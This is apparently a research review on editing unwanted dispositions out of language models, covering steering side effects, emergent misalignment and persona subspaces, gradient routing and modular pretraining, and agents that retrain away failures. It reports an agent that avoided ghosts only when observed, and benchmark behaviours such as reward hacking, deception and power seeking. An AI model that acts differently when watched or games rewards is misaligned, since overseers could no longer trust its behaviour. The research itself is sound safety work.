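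In Qwen, much of the effect on safety behaviours came through the trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, while in the two Gemma models most of it came from other sources. An editor therefore can't assume that a side effect measured in one model will appear in another. The mixed results on confidence after deleting refusal are consistent with this.

One judge model supplied nearly all the scores in the matrix. A second judge mostly agreed with it, but a human rater's ordering matched closely enough on only 4 of 15 behaviours. The method also misses changes smaller than about 0.1 points, so a pair with no significant effect may still be weakly linked.

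### Forecasting a side effect

Researchers usually use the cosine similarity between two behaviours' directions to guess whether steering one behaviour will affect the other. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if steering the first behaviour increases the second but steering the second decreases the first, it must be wrong about one of these effects. Similarity to the refusal direction was also unreliable as a safety check, because it did not predict how much steering would change refusals.

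Opposite effects are possible because producing a behaviour and recognising it can involve different directions. Ong and colleagues therefore represent each behaviour twice. A steering direction v describes how to produce it, and a probe r, trained on ordinary answers, describes how to detect it in the activations a few layers later. They also fit a matrix T that predicts how activations change between those layers. The forecast for the effect of behaviour i on behaviour j is

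rⱼᵀ T vᵢ

A two-dimensional example shows how this allows the behaviours' effects on each other to have opposite signs. Suppose T changes nothing, thoroughness has v = (1, 0) and r = (1, −1), and disclosing uncertainty has v = (0, 1) and r = (1, 1). Steering either behaviour raises its own score by 1. Steering thoroughness also raises disclosure by 1, but steering disclosure lowers thoroughness by 1. The cosine between the two steering directions is zero, so a similarity check would predict that steering one behaviour has no effect on the other. Ong and colleagues measured the same signs in the smallest model.

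The forecaster learns from between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model, while building the full matrix takes about 128,000 steered answers. For the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it correctly forecast whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right in 50% to 58%.

The new method's advantage over cosine in predicting signs is much smaller than one would expect from the argument about asymmetry. On the pairs that cosine flagged, it got the sign right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases in the three models, compared with 68%, 78% and 71% for the new method, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. Cosine is symmetric, so it predicts the same sign in both directions and must get one of the two effects wrong when their signs are opposite. This happens in 18% to 26% of the pairs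 with significant effects both ways, so cosine has to be wrong about only 9% to 13% of the individual effects in those pairs. The new method was clearly better at ranking side effects, and it also covers behaviours that have no working steering direction.

Forecasts of this quality would let an AI decide in advance which behaviours to test after an edit, or choose a weaker edit if something it valued was likely to change. But testing only the flagged behaviours would miss many of the largest effects. When the forecaster flagged a tenth of the pairs, it caught 18% to 23% of the largest effects. When it flagged half, it caught 62% to 69% and got the sign right for at least 85% of those.

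Records of earlier edits would be a better guide to the size of a side effect. How much a behaviour moved depended far more on that behaviour than on the one being steered, and a simple average of its past changes identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecaster did. Making an edit perpendicular to the directions of everything the AI wanted to keep might not prevent side effects. Ong and colleagues cite work by Bhandari and colleagues in which behaviours still interfered with each other after this kind of correction, so the AI would still have to measure what had changed.

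## Trying to edit out a broadly misaligned character

An editor has more to change in a character than in a single behaviour, because a character consists of many dispositions that appear together whatever the topic. A small amount of narrow training can give a language model a bad character. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a wider set of 48.

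Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly identical flawed code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The difference presumably lies in what the examples implied about their author.

Nadaf compares two explanations. The first is that bad answers may be evidence about who is writing, so training on them shifts the model towards a kind of author who behaves badly on every topic. The second is entanglement, meaning that narrow training may happen to use directions that also govern unrelated behaviour. The first is more hopeful for an editor, who could perhaps delete the stored author as a unit.

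### A persona subspace in the untouched model

Nadaf looked for this author in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, before any harmful fine-tuning. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes neutral answers to 12 questions in one domain, such as medicine.
2. Nadaf feeds each answer back to the model twice, once after a prompt that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes a careful and helpful writer.
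3. Subtracting the average activations of one pass from those of the other, at each of 24 layers, gives 288 vectors for the domain.
4. A matrix decomposition finds the four directions that account for most of these differences. Together they span a subspace with four of the stream's 5,120 dimensions.

The answer is identical in both passes, so the differences reflect what the prompt said about the writer. Nadaf repeated the procedure for finance, sports and code, then measured how far each pair of subspaces coincided:

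overlap = ‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖² / 4

The columns of Uᵢ are the four directions for domain i, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Uⱼ is the same for domain j, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones and about 0.0008 for random ones. The average over the six pairs was 0.513, so the model represents a reckless writer in partly the same way whether the subject is medicine or code. This shared "persona" is mostly distinct from writing style, since its overlap with a style subspace that Nadaf extracted from prompts such as formal and casual ones was 0.182.

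Because the model had already been through post-training, these measurements cannot show at which stage it acquired the persona.

### Blocking and injecting the persona

Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers broadly misaligned. When Nadaf deleted the persona directions from the activations throughout the fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

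Nadaf also added the persona to the activations of the untouched model. As the amount added increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of equal length had no such effect. These experiments are good evidence that the persona helps cause the misalignment, just as the matching experiments on refusal showed that the refusal direction helps cause refusal.

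However, blocking the persona also removed the narrow behaviour that the training examples taught, and the score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. This score comes from the same alignment ratings as the broad result, so anything that improves all the answers lowers it. Nadaf therefore could not tell whether the projection had blocked one bad character or the model's ability to represent any character.

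The timing of the deletion also mattered. Deleting the same directions from the activations of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of its misalignment, with an uncertainty interval of 17% to 52%. Once the bad character has formed, it may also affect the output in other ways.

Applying the projection to the weight updates had almost no effect on misalignment, which was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in an ordinary run. The projection stopped the trained output matrices from learning to write along the persona directions, but training could still change what they wrote along others. Later layers could presumably turn those changes into persona activity.

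### Three edits to the weights

Nadaf next tried three direct edits to the weights and measured the results with a margin:

M = log p(bad answer) − log p(good answer)

The answers are fixed pairs that another model judged in advance. The margin can detect shifts too small to change what a model writes, but it does not show how an edited model would answer. For comparison, fine-tuning on bad advice raised the average margin by about 30.

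Nadaf tested whether the bad character can be separated from the ability to portray bad characters. He found a direction for being a misaligned assistant, subtracted the part it shared with directions for quoting villains, and deleted the remainder from six output matrices of the untouched model. About 99% of the direction survived the subtraction, so the two looked almost independent. But the deletion lowered the misalignment margin by only 0.23 and the margin for portraying villains by 0.46, whereas a selective edit would have lowered the misalignment margin more. The uncertainty is large enough that a modest selective effect remains possible.

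Another edit subtracted the persona from the weight changes of three published models that had become misaligned through training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. It did not clearly reduce broad misalignment more than the narrow behaviour in any of them. The persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, close to the roughly 0.23% that twelve random directions out of 5,120 would capture, so the edit left almost all of the harmful training's changes in place.

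The last edit deleted the persona directions from six output matrices of the untouched model. Nadaf used this edit to develop a test of whether an edit removes a disposition or only hides it.

### The reconstitution test

The reconstitution test measures how easily an editor can bring back a deleted disposition without training. Nadaf injected the persona into the activations at increasing doses and recorded the smallest dose that raised the margin more than 4 above that model's starting value. If the edit had removed the disposition, the edited model should need a higher dose, or its margin should rise less steeply as the dose increases.

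| Model | Injected direction | Rise in margin per unit of dose | Smallest effective dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Original persona | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Original persona | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona extracted again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random | 1.1 | None |

The edited model needed the same dose and responded slightly more steeply. When Nadaf extracted the persona from it again, about 97% of the new directions lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared. The model was still computing the same pattern with parts the edit had left alone, including 90 of its 96 output matrices. Nadaf describes the persona as having re-formed, but nothing had regrown, because the model was not trained after the edit.

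The dose comparison is a harsh test because an injection supplies the persona directly, so a model that had completely stopped producing it could still react if its later layers were intact. Extracting the persona again is more informative, because it checks whether the edited model still produces the persona on its own. Nadaf also reports that a prompt that makes bad behaviour seem expected raised the edited model's margin, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the margin crossed the threshold.

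For an AI checking an edit to itself, this test has a practical advantage over the relearning comparison of Lee and colleagues: it can use an earlier copy of the same model instead of a similar network that never had the disposition. But the AI must know a direction for the disposition, and the test could miss a mechanism that does not use that direction.

### Edits that nobody has tried

All three edits used the same editing basis, which applies the persona's directions in the activations directly to the output matrices, so their failures are less independent than they seem. Nadaf acknowledges this and names two untried edits.

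The first would target what Nadaf calls the write core, eight directions derived from the weight changes of the three published misaligned models. In a new run on bad financial advice, these directions held 17.1% of the measured weight change, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. One of the published models was also trained on bad financial advice, which may explain part of the match. Nadaf restricted changes to the write core during training but never edited it afterwards.

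The second would ask which weights the persona actually depends on. If h is the activation at some layer and u is a persona direction, the strength of the persona is r = uᵀh. Its gradient with respect to the weights is

∇r = Jᵀu

where J shows how much each activation changes with each weight. This gradient accounts for every earlier layer that contributes to the persona, whereas the edits that Nadaf tried covered only what the output matrices write directly. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network for each test prompt.

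The results also come from a single model of 14 billion weights, in which emergent misalignment is weak. Nadaf's models gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, so the difference Betley and colleagues had found was missing or even reversed. The two kinds of training did differ in the expected direction when Nadaf measured the first weight update, but only slightly.

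### One character or several

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea of a general evil persona. They argue instead that a model generalises from bad training data most strongly to prompts it represents as similar. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's representation of each test prompt was from its average representation of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, this distance had an average correlation of −0.73 with how evil the answers later became. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported results from the best layer for each model, so predictions for single prompts would probably be weaker.

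The format of the training data mattered as well as its content. Changing the format, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

To test the persona explanation, Li and colleagues told unmodified models to act evil and looked for the same pattern. The correlation averaged only −0.08, so they conclude that emergent misalignment differs from adopting a persona. But that average combines −0.66 in one model, Olmo, with +0.69 in another. In Olmo, the evil prompt's effect followed distance about as closely as emergent misalignment did. A persona could also be active to different degrees on different prompts, so the two accounts are not strictly incompatible.

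Their results on directions are a more serious problem for an editor. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular. Deleting the medical direction from a medically misaligned model lowered its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but deleting the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%.

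Nadaf found that the three published misaligned models had shifted in almost the same direction. But all three were trained on advice, so the shared direction may reflect one family of datasets rather than a universal character. The persona subspace drawn from prompts did include code, however, so the model may have a general idea of a reckless writer that is used differently in different kinds of training.

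Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, reach a similar intermediate position. After correcting for the general tendency of activations to point the same way, they found a cosine of 0.27 between the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice. The other pairs of datasets had cosines of 0.12 or less, while repeated runs on insecure code gave 0.75 to 0.84. An editor would therefore need the particular model's version of the character.

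### Preventing the character during training

Drake and Eberstadt also found that suppressing a persona during training can strengthen it. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on bad medical advice while subtracting its misalignment direction from the activations. Average misalignment over three runs rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. In the single run that Nadaf cites, it rose from 24% to 51%. Using random directions of the same strength instead left the rate at or below the baseline.

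A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the training data favour an activation of p along the persona direction and steering adds s. The weights then learn to supply the remaining p − s, which is the activation left when steering stops after training. Steering away from the bad persona during training (negative s) therefore makes it stronger in the finished model, because the weights have learned to overcompensate, while steering towards it (positive s) makes it weaker.

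The second case is the idea behind preventive steering, one of five defences that Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. A good defence should stop the broad misalignment but still let the model learn whatever its training examples teach, including narrow bad behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model separately on harmful code, legal, medical and security data. Averaging their four sets of results gives these rates:

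| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Penalty for changing output probabilities | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty for changing activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventive steering with an "evil" direction | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Prompt telling the model it is evil during training | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
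| 5% selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The ordinary examples worked best overall. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples that the aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, then discarded refusals. Mixing in the rest nearly eliminated the broad misalignment and left the narrow behaviour intact.

The other effective defences also impaired learning on harmless tasks. With the penalty on output probabilities, the model scored at most 1% on arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. Preventive steering did no harm on those tasks, but in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model's accuracy fell from 66% to 38% when it should have risen to 91%. Most of these figures come from single runs.

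Nadaf concluded that every intervention that reduced broad misalignment also measurably reduced ability. The results with ordinary examples suggest that this is not a general rule. Drake and Eberstadt also separated misalignment from ability more cleanly in a 32-billion-weight model that learned insecure code through small adapters. Deleting the persona direction during training reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while the model still wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% when they deleted a random direction.

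All of these defences act while the character is forming. To use them, an AI that already has a bad character would need the original data and the weights from before the harmful training, so that it could repeat that training with the defences in place.

### Harder to remove, or harder to locate

In the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, broad misalignment was easier to prevent than the narrow habit. That makes sense if correction depends on exposure to ordinary examples, because ordinary text on almost any subject conflicts with a generally malicious character, while only secure code conflicts directly with a habit of writing insecure code.

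By default, though, training seems to produce the broad change. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites a finding that a narrowly misaligned solution exists, but that models learn it only when training includes an added penalty on changes to their outputs. The broad solution is more stable and efficient.

Huang and colleagues found that retraining can also make an existing bad character disappear quickly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first seemed to get an even better result in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the model appeared to resist the second round of bad training.

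The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the phenomenon is brittle, but they did reproduce emergent misalignment. Their control mainly undermines the claim that a little good training has a lasting effect. It also fits Huang and colleagues' observation that misalignment returned faster in retrained models. Retraining therefore seems to suppress a broad character easily without removing it.

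Whether a direct edit could remove one depends on finding the right weights, and Nadaf's edits mostly missed them. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, had more success with a search based on gradients. They scored each weight w by

I = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's error in predicting a harmful answer. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make that answer less likely. The researchers deleted the most harmful weights, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Deleting five to ten weights in every million sharply reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests, even when the prompts had been designed to get past its refusals.

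They then used the same approach on emergent misalignment. Deleting selected weights before harmful fine-tuning reduced the broad misbehaviour, though the models could still learn the narrow misbehaviour. Weights found with one kind of harmful data usually worked for another. Nadaf's gradient edit would follow similar logic, so there is some reason to expect it to do better than the edits that failed. However, they again made the deletions before the misalignment appeared, and in their main experiments, fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

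A broad character looks harder to locate than a narrow habit, but there is little evidence that it is inherently harder to remove. It may still be widely distributed. When Drake and Eberstadt rebuilt a medically misaligned model's weight change from its strongest components, misalignment rose steadily as they added more components. Wide distribution would not in itself make an edit imprecise, but entanglement with other representations would.

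The ability most at risk may be writing about bad characters. When Nadaf stopped training from changing the write core, the model's margin for villains' dialogue, explanations of malware and similar text fell from 9.31 to 3.50. Restricting a random set of directions instead left it at 9.56. This was a large loss for a small gain, since misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Understanding harm seems easier to preserve. The models that Orgad and colleagues edited could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, although they became more cautious and refused more harmless questions about money.

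## Networks built so that parts can be removed

Every edit described so far started from a network whose developers had not tried to keep its behaviours separate. The side effects could therefore be unavoidable when one set of weights stores many behaviours, or they could result from how developers train networks. Comparing networks that learned the same task in different ways can help distinguish between these explanations.

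### Two networks that draw the same skull

The evolved networks that Kumar and colleagues studied came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked the ones they liked, and the site made a new generation by randomly altering the networks that produced them. Visitors had no set target, so someone whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could pursue the teapot instead.

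Each network produces a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can draw each neuron's activations as a picture too.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. After 100,000 steps, the two networks produced practically identical pictures.

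Kumar and colleagues compared the networks by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes kept the two sides symmetric. In an evolved apple network, one weight only swung the stem. In the trained skull network, changing a weight produced meaningless distortions and almost always broke the symmetry. In the trained apple network, weights that changed the size of the apple also changed its stem. Kumar and colleagues chose the displayed examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but they published the full set.

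They call a representation "fractured" when the network splits the information behind one concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts. The trained network, for example, built the two halves of the skull separately, and its neurons showed no symmetry before the last layer. "Entangled" means, as before, that separate behaviours influence each other. The ideal is a unified, factored representation, which stores each concept once and keeps unrelated concepts apart.

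*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms. Two representations can be identical in everything an observer sees and still respond differently to an intervention. An edit is an intervention, so comparing the two skull images could not show which network was safer to edit.

The trained network might look orderly along directions other than single neurons and weights, which are arguably arbitrary units. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing its activations along their principal components, which made them look only slightly more organised. They also changed weights along random directions, so that the result would not depend on the choice of units. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one fell apart.

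It is harder to say which part of the evolutionary process made the difference. The evolved networks started small and grew, people selected them by taste, and nobody set a target. Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order of learning. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th generations, before anything like a face, so later features could build on it. They also cite an experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary algorithm to aim directly at Picbreeder images. The resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals. Bloat is only indirect evidence of fracture, but this result suggests that a fixed target matters more than the algorithm.

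Training a whole network does not always mix its representations of different variables. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) compares recurrent networks, which process a sequence of observations one at a time, on a task that requires inferring hidden variables. A fully trained network still kept the variables separate at the end, whereas the network that mixed them had only its input and output connections trained.

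### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on odd failures to extend their argument to language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time when the objects were three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as clear evidence that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but in 2025 the image generator in GPT-4o could add an extra thumb to a man's hand and not to an ape's.

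Such failures could also occur in a model that has a single procedure for adding, if its earlier layers gave that procedure a poorer input when the problem involved geese. Studies of models' internals, which Kumar and colleagues also cite, are better evidence of fracture. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules that each work only in a certain range. Another group found a similar collection, including rules about particular squares, in a model trained on the board game Othello. Both findings are examples of fracture in the intended sense, but they concern skills with exact answers, and a disposition might be stored differently.

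The two cases differ most obviously in the amount of data. The skull network learned from one skull, so it gained nothing by representing symmetry only once. A language model is trained on sums about every kind of object, and one procedure would solve them all. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough examples might unify a representation, perhaps through "grokking", in which a network moves from memorised answers to a general solution late in training. But they argue that GPT-4's correct answers do not show that this happened, because the trained skull network also got every pixel right. They also expect fracture to persist where data are scarce.

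The evidence from earlier sections on whether dispositions are fractured is mixed. A thoroughly fractured model would not have contained anything as general as Nadaf's persona or the common core of refusal. But different kinds of refusal and misalignment also had their own directions. Language models are probably fractured in some places and unified in others, and we can't infer the proportions from the skulls.

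Kumar and colleagues show that the same behaviour can come from an entangled network or a less entangled one, so at least some entanglement is avoidable. But they do not propose a different way to train large models, and nobody could breed a language model by choosing among 15 candidates at a time. A more practical approach is to keep gradient descent and control which weights it changes.

### Controlling where training writes

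In ordinary training, each example can change any weight in the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restricted this by blocking part of the gradient, with the blocked part depending on the example. The simplest version of the update is

Δθ = −η · m(z) ⊙ ∇L(z)

where θ is the weights, η is the step size, L(z) is the error on example z, and ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. The mask m(z) is 1 for weights that may learn from the example and 0 for the rest. If all the text on one topic can change only a chosen region, a developer can later delete that region and, ideally, the topic with it.

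Routing works even when the labels are incomplete. In one test, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same number, although nobody had routed them. They call this absorption. Once a region has useful features for a topic, the model also uses them on related text, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. Absorption makes routing more robust, but a region may also take in more than the developer wanted to delete.

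The first deletions were imprecise. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to one region of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting that region raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general web text, so the damage was greater outside the target. After a short repair on general text and an attempt to retrain the biology, the error was still 0.18 higher on the biology text and 0.03 higher on the general text.

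Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masked the gradients of the weights themselves to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. They compared this method with data filtering, which leaves the unwanted material out of the training data. Their model needed 92 million tokens of further training to reach an ordinary model's performance on biology. A model whose training data had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed the same amount, while one that had unlearned biology after training needed only 13 million. Masking the gradients slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

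### Four modules and sixteen configurations

Filtering the training data is the natural standard for removal, because a model cannot retain text it was not trained on, but each combination of topics requires a separate training run. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get all the combinations from one run, using a method they called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The team was mostly from the company AE Studio and collaborated with Anthropic.

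GRAM adds four small MLPs, the modules, beside the main MLP in every layer. In the most realistic test, each was a tenth as wide as the main one. They were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. A layer's output is

h_out = E₀(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in)

where E₀ is the main MLP, E₁ to E₄ are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training then works as follows:

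1. Text about virology passes through the general weights and the virology module, while the other modules are off.
2. The virology module always learns from the error.
3. The general weights, which include the attention blocks, stay frozen on a fixed share of these batches.
4. General text updates the general weights. Some of these batches also switch on and train a randomly chosen module, so that the model learns to work with or without one.

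After training, setting a module's switch m to 0 removes that module, and four switches give 16 possible configurations. A value between 0 and 1 partially restores a capability.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies step 3 by describing the general weights as always frozen on marked text. The experiments froze them on 70% of marked batches in a small test and on 50% in the realistic one. Roland and colleagues let the general weights learn from the remaining marked batches because complete separation made the model worse.

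To compare models, they used a measure called the compute ratio:

compute ratio = s(model's error) / s(ordinary model's final error)

Here, s is the number of training steps that an ordinary model needs to reach a given error. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts a topic as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. Even a model that has never seen the topic scores well above zero, because it learns grammar and common words from general text.

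The small test used children's stories, with four of 48 topics assigned to modules. These are the average ratios, with the last column showing what happened when the researchers retrained the models on a few stories from the removed topics:

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
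| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering on every measure, whereas retraining almost completely undid the unlearning. In one sample, a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. He finds a small alien when the module for alien encounters is on and sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

Roland and colleagues also varied how often the general weights could learn from marked stories. When those weights never could, the model scored 0.69 on the removed topics and 0.90 on general stories. When they always could, its score on general stories improved to 0.97, but its score on the removed topics rose to 0.89, and to 0.97 after retraining. Sharing what is learned improves the whole model but makes any one part harder to delete. Some entanglement therefore seems useful, which would explain why ordinary training produces it.

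In the realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each category. Removal was again about as effective as filtering, and the model did nearly as well on general text as one trained normally. Anthropic reports that deleting modules did not degrade general performance. When the researchers retrained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed category, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. This represents a limited attacker, and with much more data they would expect some recovery even from a filtered model.

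GRAM removed categories better than filtering did when half the training data had no labels. Performance on the removed categories was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower (0.96 compared with 0.99). Filtering left the unlabelled virology text in the general data, whereas GRAM's modules seem to have absorbed much of it.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and removal became more complete as the models grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the comparison across sizes covered only the configuration that kept virology. Most of the averages at 800 million weights cover just five of the 16 configurations, those with one module on or none. In a separate check, the model did as well on virology with all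 four modules on as with only one, although it had never trained with all four on.

### Why a disposition is harder to route

All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. They do not show whether a model without its virology module would fail at a practical task in virology, though prediction error is usually a good guide to ability. The developer has to choose the categories before training starts, and knowledge of any topic without a module ends up in the general weights. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

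Applying the method to dispositions raises further problems. Roland and colleagues could label virology text by its source, a library of biomedical papers, but no comparable library exists for flattery. A disposition that shows in nearly every kind of text would also appear in the general data, so the general weights would learn it. Absorption might draw some of it into a module if developers labelled enough clear examples, but the language-model experiments did not test this. They also covered only pretraining, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training, which shapes many dispositions, would erode the separation.

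Cloud and colleagues did separate two behaviours in a much simpler system. They wanted an agent to go to a diamond rather than a ghost on a grid of 25 squares, but could check which it had reached in only some episodes. The agent's network had one module for each destination. When they could check, they trained only the matching module, and otherwise they trained the whole network normally. Using only the diamond module then produced an agent that headed for diamonds. With 5% of squares open to checking, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many squares open to checking.

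An agent trained in the usual way, and penalized for visiting ghosts whenever the researchers could check, learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to visit nearby ones when not. Routing prevented this without changing the reward, so it can separate dispositions as well as knowledge, at least when there are two dispositions and each has an obvious outcome. The agent must also behave coherently after a module is deleted, and Cloud and colleagues warn that this will not generally be true. For example, an assistant without its flattery module would still need a way to respond to a person's work.

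Some entanglement may also come from the subject matter, and no training method could remove that. Much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine also helps with making a biological weapon. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible when what the developer wants to remove overlaps heavily with what they want to keep, and Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing might achieve a better trade-off. The dispositions to flatter and to be tactful may overlap in the same way, since both depend on noticing what a person hopes to hear.

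### An AI that has already been trained

Routing controls where knowledge is stored as the model learns it, so it cannot reorganize a network that ordinary training has already produced. If an AI added an empty module to itself, its existing dispositions would stay where they were. It could train a successor with modules from the start, but that may make dispositions separable only in the successor.

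Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler arrangement. They trained a model only on general text, froze it, and added a small adapter for each category. With one adapter on at a time, this did about as well as GRAM in the realistic test, but performance generally fell when several were on together. An AI that kept its present weights frozen and put new training into adapters could therefore drop a disposition it acquired later by removing the adapter, though it would also lose anything else it had learned there. The dispositions it already had would remain in the frozen weights.

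## AI agents that retrain unwanted behaviour away

Fine-tuning can still change a model's existing disposition, even if the editor doesn't know which weights produce it. People have fine-tuned models this way for years, with the problems of returning and carried-over traits described earlier, and AI agents can now do it too.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. Nobody told the agents which method to use.

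### The research loop

For each behaviour, four agents running on a smaller Claude model first survey the published research. Five Opus 4.8 agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until they stop making progress. Each repeats the same steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, before it has any results.
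3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checks the code against the rules.
4. The approved program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the model and posts the result for all five agents.

The agents have the behaviour's definition, the benchmark names and the target model's current scores, but not the test questions. The monitor rejects any method that trains on benchmark data or on text from a larger model, so an agent cannot train the target to imitate Claude.

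Chen and colleagues measure success as "safety headroom closed". For one benchmark, this is

closed = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where s₀ is the model's score before training, s is its score afterwards and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 60% of its headroom. Each behaviour has three to five benchmarks, and the overall result is their geometric mean. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% gives 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent gains little from a method that works on only one test.

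| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Target model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
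| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Claims that a given source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
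| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Each figure comes from the best of 44 to 221 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the results look somewhat better than they are.

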